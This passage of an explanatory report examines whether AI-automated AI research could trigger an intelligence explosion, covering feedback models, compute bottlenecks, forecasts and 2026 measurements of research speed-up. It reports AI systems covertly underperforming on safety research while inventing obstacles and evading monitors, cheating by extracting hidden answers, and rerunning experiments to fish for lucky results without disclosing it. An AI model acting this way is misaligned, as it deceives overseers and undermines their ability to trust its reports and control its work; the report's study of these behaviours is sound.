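Burtsev explains why fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving its own progress. In this model, a company that spends more on researchers and compute moves faster, but it also uses up the easy ideas faster. Feedback and difficulty speed up together, so their ratio stays the same. A rich company could make very fast progress with a reproduction number of 0.8, while a smaller, slower one had already passed 1.

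A company could also be past the threshold without seeing a visible jump, because gains compound slowly when the number is just above 1. If the number were 1.2 and an improvement took six months to return as better research, a small initial gain would take almost two years to double, however much the company spent on research. The steepness of the rise in test scores is therefore a poor guide to which side of the threshold a company is on. The company would have to check whether each gain in research ability does more for the next round than the previous gain did.

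Feedback can also speed up progress considerably without crossing the threshold. Burtsev simulated several cases and measured how long AI took to reach two levels of capability, one broadly human and the other well beyond that. Without feedback, AI took 24 years to reach the lower level and 96 to reach the higher. Feedback that always stayed below the threshold cut these times to 21 and 74 years. In another case, the reproduction number rose slightly above 1, then fell back well before AI reached the human level. That brief period helped cut the times to 13 and 25 years. Burtsev chose the inputs to show different kinds of behaviour and took the 24-year baseline from surveys of experts, so the differences between cases are informative, but the dates are not forecasts.

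The number fell back in that simulation because difficulty rose as AI approached the limits of existing methods. A major new idea could raise those limits and push the number up again. Self-amplifying progress might therefore come in several bursts, each ending when researchers had exhausted the latest approach.

### How laboratories can cross the threshold together

Laboratories learn from one another by reading the same papers, hiring each other's staff, using the same open-source software and sometimes buying access to each other's models. Burtsev models these links using the same kind of matrix as in the software and chips example, with laboratories in place of sectors.

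Suppose three laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7. In isolation, a gain at any one of them would gradually fade. But if each laboratory also benefits from gains at the other two, with a strength of 0.2 for each, the group's number is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.1. An advance at one laboratory improves the tools of the second, whose results help the third, and some of the benefit returns to the first.

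Burtsev compares three arrangements of this kind. When closed laboratories shared little, AI took about six years to get from the human level to the higher one. An open network took less than three years, even though its members put in 20% less effort and none was above the threshold alone. In a race between blocs, with 20% more effort but slower and more uneven sharing, AI reached the human level first and then needed about four and a half years. These inputs are illustrative too, and they assume a strength of sharing that nobody has measured.

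If real laboratories are linked this strongly, checking them one at a time could be misleading. Each could correctly find that its own loop was below the threshold while all of them were part of a larger loop above it. More secrecy would weaken the larger loop, but each laboratory would also keep more of its own gains. In Burtsev's closed arrangement, the gap between the laboratories gradually widened.

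## How fast and how far could it go?

If r is above 1, a fully automated loop accelerates. How fast progress becomes and where it ends also depend on how much researchers can achieve without more chips, where new training data comes from, how quickly one generation of AI can produce the next, and how much the software can still improve.

### Compute

A company that automated its AI research would have many researchers but relatively few experiments for them to run, because they would all have to test their ideas on the same chips. Once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

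Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and plenty of researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by planning experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they are complements, like ovens and bakers. Past a certain point, hiring more bakers without adding ovens produces hardly any more bread.

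In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that researchers and experimental compute are complements, so more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. They accept that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But it also needs experiments, and of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each roughly threefold to fourfold a year. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the elasticity in AI research were that low, they write, the explosion would fizzle out before software became even ten times as efficient. They admit that the evidence is poor and that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

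Tom Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software-only explosion, and replies to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first works out what the objection implies. In the standard economic formula, with equal weight on compute and labour and an elasticity of substitution between them (σ) below 1, adding any number of researchers to a fixed stock of chips can make progress at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times as fast.

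| Elasticity | Top speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Estimates from the wider economy mostly imply ceilings between 2 and 100. Davidson finds anything under 10 implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. Few of these options have equivalents in manufacturing. The economic estimates also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.

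Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs grow. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and better software doesn't increase their number, because companies use it to train more capable models on the same chips. Davidson points out that over the past ten years the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk, yet progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against the strict version of the objection, but it can't show what would happen if total compute stopped growing, because compute grew throughout those ten years.

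Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of compute makes little difference until the research workforce has grown about 100,000-fold. Despite the bottleneck, he estimates a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in under a year.

### Two answers from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data have 27 entries from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They then checked how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

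The price of compute fell steeply, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research spending. Companies behave this way when they can replace one input with another, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The largest training runs had grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do when something essential becomes more expensive. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

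The same spending supports opposite conclusions, depending on which input is treated as scarce. The difference matters because, in their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software-only explosion unless human researchers could have produced one by themselves.

Neither estimate is strong. The first uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed its answer, which should not have happened if the estimate described research correctly. The second depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute from one press report and applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

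Even an elasticity of exactly 1, which sets no ceiling, may not be enough for progress to keep accelerating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute at about two thirds of research spending. If the elasticity is 1 and only the labour part grows, the returns to research fall to a third of their usual value, which brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of those returns (r) below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues use the uncorrected estimates, which are between 1.2 and 1.9, to calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, provided no other bottleneck emerges. The disagreement is about whether that condition would hold.

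Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that a software-only explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might get better at this. But small experiments could also become less informative as the gap in size between them and frontier models grows.

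### Data

Frontier models got much of their knowledge from internet text. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

AI companies have partly escaped this limit on data by training models on problems with checkable answers. Much AI research offers such problems, but in biology, checking an answer may mean waiting for a laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop the loop, with AI improving fastest at AI research.

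### The length of a cycle

The growth equation assumes that improvement is continuous, with each small gain in software immediately speeding up research. In practice, somebody has to finish an improvement, and often train a new model, before it can help with the next one. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that these delays change what growth is mathematically possible.

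If every cycle of self-improvement takes six months, only ten fit into the next five years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite in that time, even if each gain is far larger than the one before. The same is true for any fixed minimum cycle length, whether a month or a second. Capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many cycles happen before then, which requires the cycles to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, because their total length has no limit. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, so capability would become infinite by the end of that time even if each cycle added only one unit.

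Ord's example of such a process comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI had taken over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after. After four years, their speed would be infinite. But doubling the speed at which the AIs think would not halve the time it takes to build a chip factory.

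Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important cycle could shrink until it takes no time, and expects an explosion to have four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over the research, the cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles at a new and much higher rate. Finally, the system approaches a limit on its ability and growth slows.

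As a simple example of the middle phases, suppose the first cycle takes six months, each later cycle takes 10% less time than the one before, and every cycle makes the software 1.5 times as efficient.

| Cycles completed | Months passed | Length of next cycle | Software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 months | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.5 months | 8 |
| 10 | 39 | 2.1 months | 58 |
| 17 | 50 | 1 month | about 1,000 |
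| 39 | 59 | 3 days | about 7 million |

If the cycles can keep shrinking without limit, their lengths add up to 60 months, and efficiency goes to infinity as month 60 approaches. If no cycle can be shorter than a month, the table stays the same for the first 50 months, so nobody could detect the limit from the results during that time. After that, efficiency rises by a factor of 1.5 every month, or about 130-fold a year. It reaches about 38,000 at month 59, instead of 7 million, and is still finite at month 60.

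The result depends heavily on the minimum. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. With a three-month minimum, the same loop would settle at about fivefold a year, roughly twice its initial rate. Companies could get below three months by improving an existing model through post-training instead of starting again, or by using efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but it is unclear how far either method can go. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each new system may take increasing resources.

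### Ceilings

Even a loop that runs at machine speed must eventually level off. *From AGI to ASI* notes that friction and natural limits usually slow this kind of growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. The height at which the curve flattens matters more than the fact that it flattens, because an explosion that ended at a thousand times today's efficiency would be very different from one that ended at a trillion times.

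Ord lists several possible ceilings on recursive self-improvement. The highest is the limit of intelligence, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world and can't predict a chaotic system very far ahead. Progress could stop well below that, because the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack what a system needs to learn certain skills, particularly knowledge that people can't put into words. The loop could stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

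Burtsev explains why an explosion can end before it reaches its ceiling. If each step becomes twice as hard whenever the remaining distance to the ceiling halves, any finite amount of feedback eventually becomes too weak to sustain the explosion, and the reproduction number falls below 1 while there is still room to improve.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

The most detailed attempt to combine these considerations is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Their model starts when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. Three inputs affect the result most.

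The first is the immediate jump in the speed of software progress. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers gave estimates that averaged about 10 times, and a simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, and assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit.

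The distance to that limit is the hardest to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of about 10,000 times. They then list ways to do better than the brain. The brain sees little data for its size, and correcting that might multiply efficiency by 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might multiply it by 3 to 300, and a better learning algorithm by 3 to 30. After combining these with several other gains and cutting the top of the range, which seemed extreme to them, they conclude software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient. They count each factor of ten as one year of recent AI progress, so the range equals 6 to 16 years of progress.

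They ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges.

| Amount of AI progress, at the recent rate | Chance of fitting it into one year | Into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These figures refer to total AI progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to compute, which the model holds fixed, so software must improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of total progress in one year.

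Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With the median inputs, software first doubles in about eleven days, and each later doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. But software progress at eight times the usual rate is already equivalent to four years of total progress per year, so making three years of progress in one year doesn't need much acceleration. Ten years of progress would need a lot of acceleration and a distant limit. In a variant that begins before full automation, with a higher r and more room to improve, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years barely changes.

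The obvious criticism is that the key inputs are guesses. Davidson and Houlden don't explain why they cap the gain from a better learning algorithm at 30 times rather than 3,000, and known physical limits hardly narrow the range. If the true range is much wider, very large explosions are more likely than the table suggests. An elasticity well below 1 would make them less likely. Davidson and Houlden assume that it is exactly 1, but with the manufacturing figure the maximum jump would be about 6, which is below their median of 8. In one variant, they let training runs shorten as progress accelerates, which hardly changes the results, but they don't set a minimum length as Ord expects.

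Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers. It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions a dramatic forecast needs. They think thirty years of AI progress in one year would require a major new paradigm or a limit to progress that is improbably far off.

### A steady speed-up

Suppose automation makes AI progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. Ord points out that each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, along with many of the dangers of an explosion. A law that took 18 months to write and pass would arrive after 15 years' worth of change. Progress could hold steady at this speed if r were exactly 1, and a feedback loop that fades slowly could look much the same for a year or two.

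Some defences would speed up as well. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that in computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Defence is harder in biology, because AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, transport and administer each dose of a vaccine. The same physical delays could slow the effects of the AI systems, since new technologies need experiments, materials and supply chains.

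## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

The forecasts above start from full automation, which no company has reached. Companies have automated parts of the work, however, and in 2026 some of them began to publish figures on the effect. These cover three different things:

- activity, meaning how much code people and agents write and how many experiments they run
- productivity, meaning how much useful research each person gets done
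- progress, meaning how quickly the models improve.

A company could write eight times as much code and do three times as much useful research per person, yet improve its models only 1.5 times as fast, because some of the code has little value and research also needs compute. The feedback loop depends on how fast models improve, but companies mostly publish figures on activity, such as the amount of code written, because it is much easier to count.

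### Activity

Before February 2025, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote a few per cent of the code that the company merged. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. Engineers also merged more code, with the typical engineer merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

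An online discussion of the eightfold figure, started by Thomas Kwa of METR, includes the following argument. Suppose coding takes half of an engineer's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, the engineer could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. If code output rises eightfold, then either AI is also speeding up the other work, or engineers are writing more code per project and starting projects they would once have skipped.

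In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says that work of this kind wouldn't have happened without AI, so it would be wrong to count the fixes as four years saved.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives similar figures for that company. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

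That figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown significantly since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Research code was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring have grown notably since. One team stopped its troubleshooting sessions for researchers after attendance fell. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output, but its share would look small in any case because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

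### Productivity inside the companies

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning an AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The system still needs considerable direction. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have inflated the success rates.

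In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then an internal model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

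METR (2026) objected more strongly to a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk, citing the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Tests with a fixed score don't depend on self-assessment. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

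This result is strong evidence that Claude got better at optimising code, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved. Engineers have already optimised the code that trains frontier models, so there is much less left to gain. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

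Anthropic also had agents work on the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while a team of Claude agents reached 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

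The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this was more than code optimisation. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents probably also worked about ten times as many hours as the two people, so the two percentages don't compare an agent's skill with a person's. The extra hours are still an advantage of AI, because a company can buy more agent hours much more easily than it can hire researchers.

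The last of Anthropic's tests concerns judgement. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

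With 129 cases, chance could shift each percentage by eight or nine points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic also selected moments when the human had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, Mythos Preview would beat researchers more than half the time overall only if the researchers chose badly at more than two thirds of all such moments. This test is therefore evidence that Claude would be useful as a second opinion, but much weaker evidence that it could direct the research.

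### Tests by outsiders

Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips each and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was too recent for either model to have seen.

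Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. This fell to 15% after Epoch AI excluded gains from reruns and adjusted for the method slowing training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. When they got stuck, both models reran nearly identical experiments, which makes a useless method look better because one run will eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. A company that used such agents would need people to check all their results.

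Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, came closer but still fell short. This suggests that the agents have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. However, the comparison covers only one method. It is also hard on the AI, because Epoch AI chose a successful published method that most human researchers would probably not have matched either with the same amount of compute.

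The agents that worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers failed in a different way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in the summary *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims on the first of six days and never fundamentally changed their approach. When their own AI reviewers pointed out problems, they added caveats to the paper instead of doing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

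Some of these failures look easier to fix than others. Better software around the model could make an agent use its whole budget, but nobody knows how to train a model to recognise which ideas deserve another try. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have been biased towards their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some team members were already known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself.

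These tests used models from mid-2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that led its capabilities index.

### Time horizons

METR has the best-known long-term measure of what AI agents can do. It gives models tasks, most of them in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

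The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (roughly tenfold a year), compared with every seven months (a little more than threefold a year) under an earlier trend. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

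The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

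Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

Longer time horizons show that the models are getting better, but not why. Companies have been adding compute and training their models heavily on programming, and both would lengthen time horizons even if AI did no research.

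### Is progress itself faster?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. They then used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation in detail.

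| Analysis | Speed of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this substantially uncertain. By that estimate, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

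The result depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progress at the old rate. Adding the latest internal models makes this reading much harder to defend. METR suggests that the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

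Outsiders can't check the central conclusion and have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment and was free to say what kinds of evidence were missing. The estimate is credible because METR saw much more than it could publish.

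Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Whether the speed-up has reached two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

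If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity much more than twofold, because progress comes from both compute and software, and compute has not been growing any faster than before (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If compute and software each normally provide half of the progress, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

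Software progress in turn depends on researchers and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report roughly twelvefold gains from the latest internal models.

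That agreement is less impressive than it looks. Ho and Whitfill cite spending figures that suggest compute matters twice as much as labour. If so, labour would have to increase by a factor of 8 to 27, even before adjusting for new ideas becoming harder to find. The staff's own estimates are also the kind of evidence that METR had criticised in May.

Cotra and Mowshowitz observe that a simple extrapolation of the speed-up would lead to superintelligence or full recursive self-improvement within about a year. This assumes that the acceleration compounds, which one measured speed-up can't show, because a feedback loop that later fades can also start fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

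Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company attributed the result to extra compute and organisational investment.

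Kavukcuoglu said a few weeks later that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's gains. This may still be true, because AI could have supplied much of the extra effort needed to keep progress steady as ideas got harder to find, without speeding it up. Something may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu, as the chief of a company in a competitive market, may have described its prospects more favourably than its researchers had.

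Public test results are similarly mixed. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none on a set of machine-learning tasks that models had to solve without external tools, though it had too little early data on those tasks to be confident. Companies have trained their models especially hard on programming and mathematics, so part of the acceleration may reflect that focus.

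### Uneven help

AI may not help equally with all kinds of AI research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

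The poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research involves deliberately making models behave badly, for example by teaching them to evade monitoring. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the gap, but it grew during the reinforcement learning stage of post-training.

If the gap is similar in everyday work, automation speeds up research on keeping models under control less than research on making them more powerful. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the figures on agent activity would not show it either, because an agent that quietly does poor work still adds hours to the total.

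### How the findings fit together

The companies' results and the outside tests conflict less than they appear to. Agents do best when they have a clear score and a starting point with a lot of room for improvement, as in Anthropic's training-speed test. They achieved little in Epoch AI's test, where they had a clear score but a strong method to beat. On the two unpublished papers, they had no score to guide them, and the experts rejected the results. Frontier research includes all of these situations, so no single test is a good guide to the overall effect.

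All the sources are consistent with large productivity gains on well-specified work. They also all report that people were still choosing the direction of research in the autumn of 2026, and none describes a company that had automated the whole research process.

METR's estimate for Anthropic and Google DeepMind's estimate for itself differ on whether the gains from AI have already made models improve faster. Both could be right if Anthropic uses AI more effectively or if the two indices measure different abilities, but neither company has published enough data for outsiders to tell. METR's estimate is the stronger evidence because it came from an outside investigation. The most reasonable reading seems to be that progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 2, mostly because of AI. The case for a similar acceleration across the industry is much weaker.

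## Which measurements would show that the loop is closing?

A company whose progress has roughly doubled in speed might be at the start of an intelligence explosion, or it might have had one large boost from AI that will soon wear off. To find out which, it has to measure the loop in which AI helps build better AI, as well as the models that loop produces. The loop is closed once AI can do every step without people.

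*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking this automation. Some measure ability (what AI could do if a company let it). Others measure use (what it actually does), effect (whether models improve faster as a result) or oversight (whether people still understand the work and catch its mistakes). Ability usually changes first, because a model has to be capable of a job before anyone can hand it over. Effects come last, because a better training method improves nothing until it has been used to train a model. Tests of ability therefore give the most warning, but they are the least direct evidence of what a company or government most wants to know.

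### Ability

Most tests of research ability cover engineering. RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering tasks, MLE-bench uses problems from machine-learning competitions, and PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce published papers from scratch. These tests are fairly cheap to run, and developers often publish the results. But a model may have seen the answers during training, and real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback. Once models get almost everything right on a test, it also can't measure further improvement.

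Toner and colleagues arrange the skills of AI research as a ladder. The bottom rung is software and hardware engineering, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. When they published their report in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Realistic benchmarks would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. This gap is serious because evidence about those rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long models take to master each rung. If models took three years to master engineering but only one to master experiments, they might master the next rung even faster.

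Another approach is to give the same research tasks to people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. If the mixed teams stopped doing better than AI alone, people would no longer be adding anything to those tasks. Chan and colleagues warn that the result depends on the participants and the tasks, since well-defined tasks favour AI. It also depends on the rules for working together. If the person mainly reviews the AI's work and the mixed team does better than AI alone, human review is still useful, but if the two divide up the work, the result doesn't measure the value of review.

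### Use

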